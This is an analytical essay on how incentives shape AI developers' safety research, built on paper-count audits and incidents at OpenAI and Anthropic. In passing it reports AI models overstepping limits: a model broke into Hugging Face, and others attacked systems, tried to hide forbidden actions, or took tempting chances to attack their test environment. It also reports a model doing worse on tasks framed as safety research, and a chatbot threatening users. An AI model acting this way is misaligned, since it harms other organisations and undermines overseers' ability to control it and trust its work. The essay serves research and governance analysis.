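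| Honest AI | 3 (4%) | Greater trust | Unlikely soon | Large |
| Safety by design | 2 (3%) | Little | Little unless it succeeds | Unlikely soon |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 (3%) | Fewer leaks of personal data | Helps with the EU's right to erasure | Little |
| Model organisms | 1 (1%) | May alarm the public | May prompt new rules or liability | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Weak, as nobody knows whom to blame | Weak for the same reason | Growing as AI systems meet one another |
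| Control | 0 | Little outside the field | None known | Little, though it might make a misaligned model safe enough to use |

The first four categories account for 69 of the 80 papers.

### How incentives push research

Human feedback is the category with the most papers, and all three incentives favour it. Even here, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer techniques that already worked over speculative ones such as debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person judges.

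A company's reputation benefits mostly from work that prevents visible failures. In 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called Sydney that threatened users, and more robust behaviour would have spared the company some embarrassment. When several companies' systems cause a failure together, the public doesn't associate it with any single company, so none has much reason to study such failures.

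Regulation can also discourage research. A company that builds a deceptive model to study deception gives lawmakers evidence for new rules. The research may also give a court evidence of negligence if a product later fails in the same way, because it shows the company knew this was possible. Companies have a strong incentive to work on evaluations because they want to design the tests that regulators will use, but they also benefit if those tests are easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore wanted governments and philanthropists to fund evaluations regardless of how much companies spent on them.

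The three incentives don't fully explain the counts. Interpretability has little direct appeal to customers, yet it had the second-highest number of papers. Anthropic wrote 12 of the 19 interpretability papers (17 by another figure in the same study), and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than ordinary business reasons. They left company values out of their analysis, partly because it isn't clear how a general wish to reduce risk would favour one subject over another.

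Honest AI is also a problem for the theory, because it would make products much more useful but was the subject of only three papers. Companies may have done little of this research, or they may have done a lot and kept it from competitors. A count of papers can't easily refute an analysis in which commercial value can explain both more research and fewer publications.

The counts have other weaknesses. A paper by two people counts as much as one by thirty. The search also missed some relevant work. DeepMind has a team for game theory and multi-agent research and had built a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems, but the search missed those papers because they had the wrong first author or lacked the right words in their titles. Most importantly for harms such as emotional reliance, the study left out research on reducing risks from systems already in use. It shows only how companies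 divided their published work on large-scale risks.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Both leaders left, and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly turned down requests for chips. Delaney and colleagues note that Leike went on to similar research at Anthropic.

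Outsiders could not have checked the pledge, because OpenAI hadn't published how much computing power it had, what counted towards the 20%, or how much the team would get each year. The pledge also covered a fixed amount of computing power, which would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more. If a company with 100,000 chips reserves 20,000 for safety and then triples its total every year, the reserved chips make up under 7% of the total after one year and just over 2% after two. For others to hold a company to such a promise, it would have to pledge a share of the computing power it has at any given time, define what counts towards that share, and report the figure regularly.

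### Astra and the cost of monitoring

OpenAI moved resources much faster in August 2026, when one of its own thresholds required it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring of the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

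OpenAI was already dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release and held back its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI said that tighter security had taken substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Staff gave priority to safety and alignment work when moving projects into more secure computing environments. The company restarted the large run on August 28 and confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached Critical.

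Monitoring also requires ongoing computing power and staff time. Automated systems check what a model is doing and pass suspicious activity to more thorough checks and then to staff. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors, though the figure varies widely between projects. If a company uses 100 units of computing power in total, and the activity it monitors uses 30 of them, monitoring adds about 6 units, so Constantin's description of it as "a fifth of the machine" overstates its size. The 20% is also not comparable with the Superalignment pledge, which was for research.

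Before August, OpenAI had focused its monitoring where it thought the danger was greatest. It monitored some high-risk projects, but not the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

In later tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks along with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI had changed several kinds of training between the two models, so the results don't show which investment helped most.

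Cybersecurity also has a commercial advantage over most other safety subjects. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of AI for defending against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. A safeguard that can distinguish defenders from attackers protects the public and lets the company sell its strongest model to more customers. Research on emotional reliance has no comparable market and could well lead people to use the product less.

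At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. If OpenAI follows this rule, a training run may have to wait for safety staff to finish their analysis. Management would then have a commercial reason to hire more safety staff, but would also be tempted to accept less thorough documentation.

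### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In mid-August, while OpenAI was tightening these controls, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) and *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report. By this account, senior staff in existing teams took over biological risk, cybersecurity and other subjects. Nobody appears to have lost their job.

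"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web. The publication added the reply to Constantin's article on August 18 and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment first. The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. The Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its report.

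Much of the disagreement between Constantin and OpenAI is about what counts as a team. Neither disputes that senior people in existing teams now lead the work on individual risks. Constantin objects that no single team has an overall view of the risks any more, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain has one.

The new structure may well be better for risks that have been assigned to a leader. A biologist who works alongside the people building biological safeguards can get a problem fixed quickly, whereas a separate team might have to persuade them to fix it. The structure looks worse for other risks. The three subjects that the spokesperson named are OpenAI's three Tracked Categories. None of the three leaders could be responsible for a model that undermines its own safeguards or persuades voters, and Jain would have to notice that and find people to work on it.

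### Interpretability teams turn to nearer problems

Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that Anthropic's interpretability team, whose research the company was best known for, had moved away over the past year from its main long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and also does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

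Lindsey attributes the change partly to how models have behaved. Some have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Newer models also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so relying on what they write is riskier. The team has spent considerable effort investigating incidents, a job that hardly existed when it chose its original goal.

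Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems the team could solve directly and measure progress on.

Companies have good reasons to favor practical work. Researchers who study real failures quickly learn whether their tools work, and a complete theory of neural networks that arrives in 2036 won't help with a model released next spring. But if every company favors practical work, fewer people will study the long-term questions, and today's practical tools came partly from earlier research on those questions. Universities could do some of this long-term research. Delaney and colleagues thought interpretability suited universities particularly well because researchers can make progress without the largest models and can publish their findings.

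### How the 2024 predictions turned out

Delaney and colleagues predicted where companies would put more effort by analyzing incentives. Their predictions have been fairly accurate, though often not for the reasons they gave.

The researchers expected control to grow if people outside the companies showed that it was promising. OpenAI now describes monitoring and containment as a second layer of defence in case a powerful model is misaligned, which is very close to the researchers' definition of control. But a break-in by one of its own models forced the company to expand this work so quickly. The researchers had also wondered whether companies would avoid techniques that imply their models have unwanted intentions. OpenAI openly discussed the possibility of such intentions after the break-in.

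They predicted more work on honesty and, once models began to misbehave seriously, on power-seeking. The training that OpenAI now applies across more stages of its most advanced runs includes honesty about a model's actions and limitations. In October 2026, Anthropic's alignment team published a report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use. Such actions include more than power-seeking, so the report supports the second prediction only loosely.

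The prediction about model organisms is harder to judge. Delaney and colleagues thought fear of bad publicity would deter most companies from working on them. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both publishing embarrassing details about their real models, so that fear seems weaker than they expected. But the most serious incidents involved other organisations' systems and would have been difficult to keep quiet. Studying a real failure is also different from building a model organism, which is designed to fail.

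Delaney and colleagues correctly predicted that interpretability wouldn't shrink much as a subject, but its aims changed, which a count of papers might not have shown. Lindsey's reasons don't include laws about explaining AI decisions, which Delaney and colleagues had emphasised as a regulatory incentive.

Regulation has more clearly influenced what companies document. Californian and European rules led OpenAI to write the second framework, which put manipulation back on its list.

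A final prediction was that AI would do more of the safety research itself. Anthropic has automated a search for weaknesses in its classifiers, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. But models may not work equally well on every subject. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse on tasks framed as safety research.

Developers have an incentive to fund safety research because poor safety can stop them from doing their own research. This incentive now seems very strong, but the 2024 analysis gave it little weight. In August, OpenAI couldn't continue some of its most valuable training until it had better security and monitoring. The incentive directs money towards research on models that attack computers or deceive their developers, but not towards research on harms that leave the developer's own computers running normally, such as bad medical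 advice.

### One budget, three rankings

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 60 safety researchers, each of whom costs $1 million a year including computing power, so its annual budget is $60 million. It wants to divide the researchers among three harms: help with a biological weapon, bad medical advice, and emotional reliance on its chatbot.

Its managers consider ranking the three harms by *severity* (how bad the worst single case could be), *people affected* (how many people the harm reaches in an ordinary year) or *tractability* (how much an extra researcher could achieve). For each ranking, they divide ten points among the harms and assign six researchers per point.

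| Ranking | Biological weapon | Bad medical advice | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| By severity | 8 points, 48 researchers | 1 point, 6 researchers | 1 point, 6 researchers |
| By people affected | 1 point, 6 researchers | 6 points, 36 researchers | 3 points, 18 researchers |
| By tractability | 3 points, 18 researchers | 5 points, 30 researchers | 2 points, 12 researchers |

Each budget is defensible. A weapon could kill more people than the other harms combined, though such weapons hurt nobody in most years. Bad medical advice reaches many people, and researchers can reduce it quickly because doctors can tell them which answers are wrong. Researchers make slower progress on emotional reliance because they have to follow people for months to learn whether a change helped.

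The managers could multiply the points for each harm and assign that many of the 60 researchers to it, which gives 24 for weapons, 30 for medical advice and 6 for emotional reliance. Somebody might object that an epidemic is far more than eight times as bad as one patient's death. If weapons get 80 for severity instead of 8, the split becomes about 52, 7 and 1, so a single judgement that no experiment can settle moves about 28 researchers to weapons.

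The formula also treats every researcher as equally useful, but the first few to work on a subject usually achieve the most. Two people could write a basic test for emotional reliance and measure how common it is, while a 52nd person on weapons might add very little. A sensible developer would give every harm on its list at least two or three people before using a ranking to divide the rest.

It would also leave some people unassigned. If all 60 people have projects when a model breaks into another company's systems, managers have to take staff from whatever work seems least urgent that week, which will often be work on a harm that develops slowly and has no deadline. Keeping six people unassigned would cost $6 million a year. In quiet months, they could join the smallest teams.

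## Checking which harms the research covers

Counts of published papers, like the one by Delaney and colleagues, can also help outsiders look for harms that few papers address. An audit like this requires few resources, and anyone can repeat it. But the auditor has to make several choices that can greatly change the result.

### Five choices in an audit

An auditor first chooses where to look for papers. For example, if researchers found that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Swahili than in English, but published their paper only on a company's website, a search of conference proceedings would miss it.

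The auditor then has to decide whether safety means preventing any harm to users, or only preventing catastrophes and keeping powerful models under control. Under the narrower definition, the Swahili paper counts as fairness research rather than safety research.

Next, the auditor sorts the papers by subject, using keywords, a language model or their own judgement. The Swahili paper could go under medicine, bias or testing, but many audits allow only one label per paper.

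The fourth choice is the denominator. Ten medical papers would be 10% of a company's 100 safety papers but 1% of its 1,000 papers on AI. Finally, the auditor needs something to compare the share with, because nobody knows what percentage of a company's papers ought to be about medicine. Auditors have compared a company's share with those of universities and rival companies, and with its own share in earlier years.

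### How Strauss and colleagues counted

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked directly at harms from everyday use. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington) from January 2020 to March 2025.

They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for titles and abstracts containing terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own websites, leaving out system cards. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI.

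To find the safety papers, the researchers first kept those with at least one word from a list that included "risk", "bias" and "evaluation". An OpenAI model then checked the titles and abstracts, which left 1,178 papers. Their definition of safety covers work on identifying or reducing harm before or after release, so it is much broader than the one Delaney and colleagues used in 2024.

Many AI papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues gave each institution credit for its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. Counted this way, the companies had 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities had 3,578. About 17% of the companies' papers were on safety, compared with 12% of the universities'.

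The companies' safety papers concentrated on alignment and testing, while universities did much more work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also used two language models to identify which testing papers dealt substantively with AI in real use. They classified only about 15 to 35% of the papers this way, with little difference between companies and universities.

To check which harms the papers covered, the researchers ran a separate keyword search on all the generative AI papers, whether or not they counted as safety research. They searched for eight subjects, including medicine, misinformation and persuasion. They found 67 company papers (4% of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6% of the universities' output).

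The 4% is a share of generative AI papers in general, not of safety papers alone. Only about a quarter of the medical papers and fewer than a fifth of the finance papers counted as safety papers. With both groups combined, roughly 16% of the safety papers dealt with one of the eight subjects, nearly three times the share among all the generative AI papers, which was under 6%.

### The topics as shares of output

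The universities published 2.3 times as many papers as the companies, so comparing raw counts makes the companies look worse on every topic. The table therefore shows each count as a share of the group's total output. The counts come from Strauss and colleagues and are adjusted for authorship.

| Topic | Company papers | Share of company output | University papers | Share of university output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
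| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Behavioural harms | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

Companies devoted a clearly smaller share of their papers to medicine and misinformation than universities did. They published 9 papers on medicine and 8 on misinformation, and would have needed about 23 on each to match the universities' shares. They devoted twice the universities' share to accuracy, which mostly means hallucinations and factual errors. On behavioural harms, such as flattery and persuasion, they were less than one paper short of matching the universities' share.

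If the papers were a random sample, chance alone would rarely produce gaps as large as those in medicine, misinformation and accuracy. The gap in finance could easily be due to chance, and the last four rows contain too few company papers for much of a comparison.

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" behavioural and business risks that arise after release. The research shares suggest that universities neglect behavioural harms about as much, so causes specific to companies can't fully explain the neglect.

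Counting citations instead of papers also changes the comparison. The companies' 9 medical papers had 1,239 citations, and the universities' 53 had 880. Medicine accounts for about 1% of each group's citations. But citation totals can depend on a handful of papers. An OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions seems to be missing from the data, and its roughly 13,000 citations would have raised OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters.

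### What the keyword search could miss

The medical search used the terms "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance". It would miss a paper about patients and doctors if none of them appeared in the title or abstract. Researchers at a university with a teaching hospital may also use these terms more than a company's researchers do, which would exaggerate the gap.

An auditor could estimate how many papers the search missed by reading a random sample of 300 that it rejected. If six of them (2%) were about medicine, the search would have missed about 100 medical papers among the roughly 5,000 it rejected, more than the 62 it found.

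The behavioural list included "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasion", but also "reward-hacking", in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developer wanted. Reward-hacking may affect nobody outside the company. The list had no words for loneliness or emotional attachment. Strauss and colleagues state that none of the behavioural papers covered addiction or relationships with chatbots, but this search was not well suited to finding such papers.

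The audit also leaves out system cards, which are often the only place developers report safety tests, and any work that companies don't publish. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all built tools for this.

The audit ends in March 2025, the month in which OpenAI and MIT published their study of emotional use. The study's title contains none of the behavioural keywords, so the search could have missed it anyway. The audit also predates OpenAI's flattering update and its tests for emotional reliance. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) is a peer-reviewed version of the audit, published in *IEEE Access*, but it covers the same papers and dates.

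### Counts of conference papers

Two newer audits cover later research by searching the proceedings of major conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences had accepted since 2019, and counted 2,328 as safety papers. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which hadn't yet taken place.

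Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Testing for dangerous capabilities had 55 papers, control had 9 and biological risk had 3.

This count describes the whole field more than it describes developers. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had authors on 107, 74 and 51 of the safety papers, which is at most a tenth of the total. The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears.

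*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) counted 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including three that specialise in ethics. Safety rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics, at 6.0%. The two audits give similar figures for safety in 2025, but they used nearly the same definition and language models from the same family, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

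Silva also recorded what evidence each paper relied on. About 94% of the safety papers used automated scores, and only 0.8% drew on systems in real use. Only 11% of the safety papers' abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% for ethics papers. This is a strict measure, because a paper can help prevent a harm without mentioning it in the abstract, and Silva didn't count general references to catastrophe.

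### How the definition settles part of the answer

The first conference count sorts papers into four classes: safety, ethics and fairness, truthfulness and reliability, and everything else. A paper about a chatbot that invents drug doses would probably count as truthfulness, and the Swahili paper as fairness. Neither would then count as safety, however much harm it might prevent. This count therefore can't show that safety researchers ignore fairness, because it classifies fairness papers separately from safety papers by definition.

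To measure how much the definition of safety matters, Silva compared results with those of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which uses a broader definition that includes robustness and explainability. Silva had also collected 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, and only 27% of these met Silva's definition. Silva classed most of the rest as reliability or general machine learning. The two audits' labels matched for 81% of the ethics papers.

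Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of safety and ethics papers between 2020 and 2025, whereas Silva found nearly twice as many on ethics as on safety. The studies didn't cover exactly the same conferences, but how they defined safety and ethics clearly matters.

An auditor's choice of papers can also predetermine the result. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from safety labs and researchers. They found that ethics research had long dealt with tangible harms, while safety research mostly tried to anticipate risks from what models can do. They also found shared concerns, including transparency and weak governance. But they had excluded safety papers about particular applications, such as AI for electrical grids, so their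 safety collection was bound to contain fewer concrete uses.

The definition classes most work on social bias as ethics, so it isn't surprising that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race. To get around this problem, Silva also checked the language of all 254 papers that focus on race, whichever class they were in. Only three described racial harm in safety terms. Several of the others found that filters for toxic language, or alignment training itself, harmed speakers of African American English and other racialised users. A safety team would want to know that, but would miss it if they read only the papers labelled "safety".

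### Few papers on biological weapons

The first conference count found three papers on biological risk and Silva found one, although OpenAI and Anthropic both rank biological weapons among their top risks. If the number of papers measured effort, the companies would seem to be ignoring one of their main priorities.

One better explanation is that researchers have good reason to keep some work private, because a detailed paper on how a model helps someone make a pathogen could help an attacker. Developers also report some results in system cards, which neither count includes. They pay outsiders to attack their biological safeguards too, and that work may never lead to a paper.

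The labels also hide some of the published work, because both audits gave each safety paper one main subject. A paper about a classifier that blocks weapons instructions could go under safeguards, and one that tests a model's knowledge of viruses could go under dangerous capabilities.

The same caution applies less strongly to emotional reliance and medical advice, because a company has much less reason to fear that a study of lonely users will help an attacker. It may still keep the study private for worse reasons, such as avoiding embarrassment or a lawsuit.

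### Company posts and release reports

Some auditors look at what companies publish on their websites. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) covers 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. A language model judged from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share had fallen at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at DeepMind.

This may only mean that Anthropic began to publish more about products such as Claude Code, as the post suggests, and not that it was doing less safety research. Blog posts and research papers also take very different amounts of work. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so a single post can move its safety share for an average year by 17 percentage points. The post doesn't divide safety into harms, so it can't show whether any of the companies neglects medicine.

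The counts of papers leave out the reports that developers publish when releasing models, including system cards. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) read 186 of these reports for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result) on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, environmental impact, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

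The developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for evaluations by outsiders. Part of this gap exists because Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for work on each subject. Outside studies that didn't cover bias were therefore left out of the average for bias, while developers' reports that didn't cover it were included with a score of 0.

Changes over time are better evidence, because Reuel and colleagues scored developers' reports the same way each year. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release. Environmental reporting fell after the third quarter of 2023 and stayed low. The trend for bias is less clear. The average score across all developers rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter studied, but that quarter covered only 11 models.

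### Why the gaps might exist

Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps to commercial incentives, a philosophy that prioritizes existential risk, and outsiders' lack of data. The counts could also be similar if developers kept their research secret or left it to the companies that build on their models.

Commercial incentives explain the companies' lead on accuracy well, because customers may stop paying for a chatbot that makes things up. Ten interviews that Reuel and colleagues held with people at companies and non-profits that develop models also provide direct evidence. One person at a company said that such evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company downplayed bias in the current political climate. Another interviewee thought companies had stopped reporting environmental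 impacts because they didn't want to look bad. Meta and others had reported these impacts before, so a lack of methods can't explain the decline.

Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common these motives are. The incentive is also harder to apply to medicine. OpenAI would benefit from showing that ChatGPT's health feature gives reliable advice, but publishing a list of the feature's errors could help someone sue.

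Silva found that control, scheming, dangerous-capability testing and biological risk together made up only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%. This is weaker evidence than it seems that concern about catastrophe doesn't shape developers' safety research, because most conference authors don't work for developers and the labels describe what researchers studied, not why. For example, a team may study interpretability because it fears that a future model will deceive people, but its paper would still be labelled interpretability.

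The companies' frameworks are better evidence that the potential for catastrophe affects priorities, since OpenAI's criteria kept persuasion off its list. Silva points out that most such frameworks set no trigger for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. In an audit by Reuel and colleagues, Cohere scored 1.83 for reporting on bias and Anthropic scored 1.22. Google scored 2.0 even though it isn't one of Silva's exceptions, so the scores don't consistently fit the idea that companies study what their frameworks cover.

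Universities aren't bound by those frameworks, yet they devoted the same small share of their research to behavioural harms. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to concern about existential risk, which they say also spread to universities through centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. A simpler explanation is that universities lack data on systems in real use. Even among the ethics papers in Silva's audit, most of which mention harm to people, only 4.8% drew on such systems.

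The companies have the logs, so missing data can't explain their gap, but they may lack good methods. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that designing new evaluation frameworks takes an enormous amount of time. Roytburg and Miller describe a similar complaint about ethics research, that engineers can't easily turn a call for justice or inclusion into a change to a model.

Secrecy affects how much a company publishes. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite reporting that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. But secrecy can explain a gap between subjects only if a company withholds a larger share of its research on some subjects than on others. If it published half as much on every subject, medicine would still make up the same share of its publications.

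Developers may be leaving the work to deployers, which could explain a lack of safety research on medicine and finance. A hospital supplier or a bank knows its users, and a developer may reasonably expect it to test its own product. This doesn't explain a lack of research on misinformation well, since no deployer is responsible for testing how well a model writes propaganda. It also wouldn't justify a lack of research on emotional reliance on ChatGPT, because OpenAI deploys ChatGPT itself.

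### The case for concentrating on severe risks

Developers and universities may cover more harms together if developers concentrate on research that nobody else can do, instead of dividing their papers among harms the same way universities do. University researchers can test the medical advice of any chatbot on sale, but only the developer, or someone it invites, can study a model before release, remove its safeguards or watch what happens during training.

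The severity of a harm also matters, as it does in OpenAI's criteria. A risk that is unlikely in any given year can still deserve a large share of the research if the harm would be severe, and a count of papers doesn't measure severity.

General research can also reduce harms that its papers don't mention. For example, a better method for getting a model to express uncertainty would help people asking about drug doses or contracts. An auditor would probably classify that research under alignment or honesty and not count it as work on medical harms.

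However, OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users showed that alignment research doesn't automatically help with everyday harms. Roytburg and Miller also describe a "distraction" argument that concern about unlikely future disasters takes money and attention from harms that people already suffer, especially people in marginalised groups. The argument is strongest for neglected harms, where a little work would help a lot.

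The argument that developers should do the work only they can do also supports more research on some everyday harms. Studying slow harms in developers' own usage data should rank fairly high, since outsiders can't see that data. Medical advice is a weaker case, since outside doctors can test much of it themselves.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Nobody appears to have extended Strauss and colleagues' topic search to company papers published since March 2025. A new count would show whether the gaps remain, but finding out why would take other evidence.

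| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial incentive | Managers rejected studies that might reduce use, or approved them only after a lawsuit | Courts, regulators and former staff |
| Concern with catastrophe | Everyday harms got few staff even when a study was cheap and carried no commercial risk | The developer, or assessors working inside it |
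| Lack of data | Outside researchers published much more on a harm after they got usage data | Developers and the researchers they admit |
| Secrecy | Internal projects covered harms that the company's papers left out | An assessor who can read a confidential list of projects |
| Work left to deployers | Hospitals, banks and schools had test results that the developer relied on | Deployers |

The explanations can all be true at once, so it helps to find out which one matters most for a particular harm. An assessor could ask the developer for a list of every safety project from the past year, with its subject, staff numbers and whether the company published it. If the developer had ten people working on emotional reliance and no papers, the problem would be that it kept the work secret. If it had nobody working on it, the assessor could ask whether anyone had proposed such a study and, if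 so, why managers turned it down.

Outsiders can test one explanation, that frameworks direct research, without waiting for access. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. If the explanation is right, DeepMind's published work on manipulation should have grown relative to OpenAI's since then. The five companies together published only about six papers on behavioural harms in more than five years, so an auditor would have to include system cards and blog posts to have enough to compare. The auditor would also need to look separately at the manipulation work that the European Code of Practice requires.
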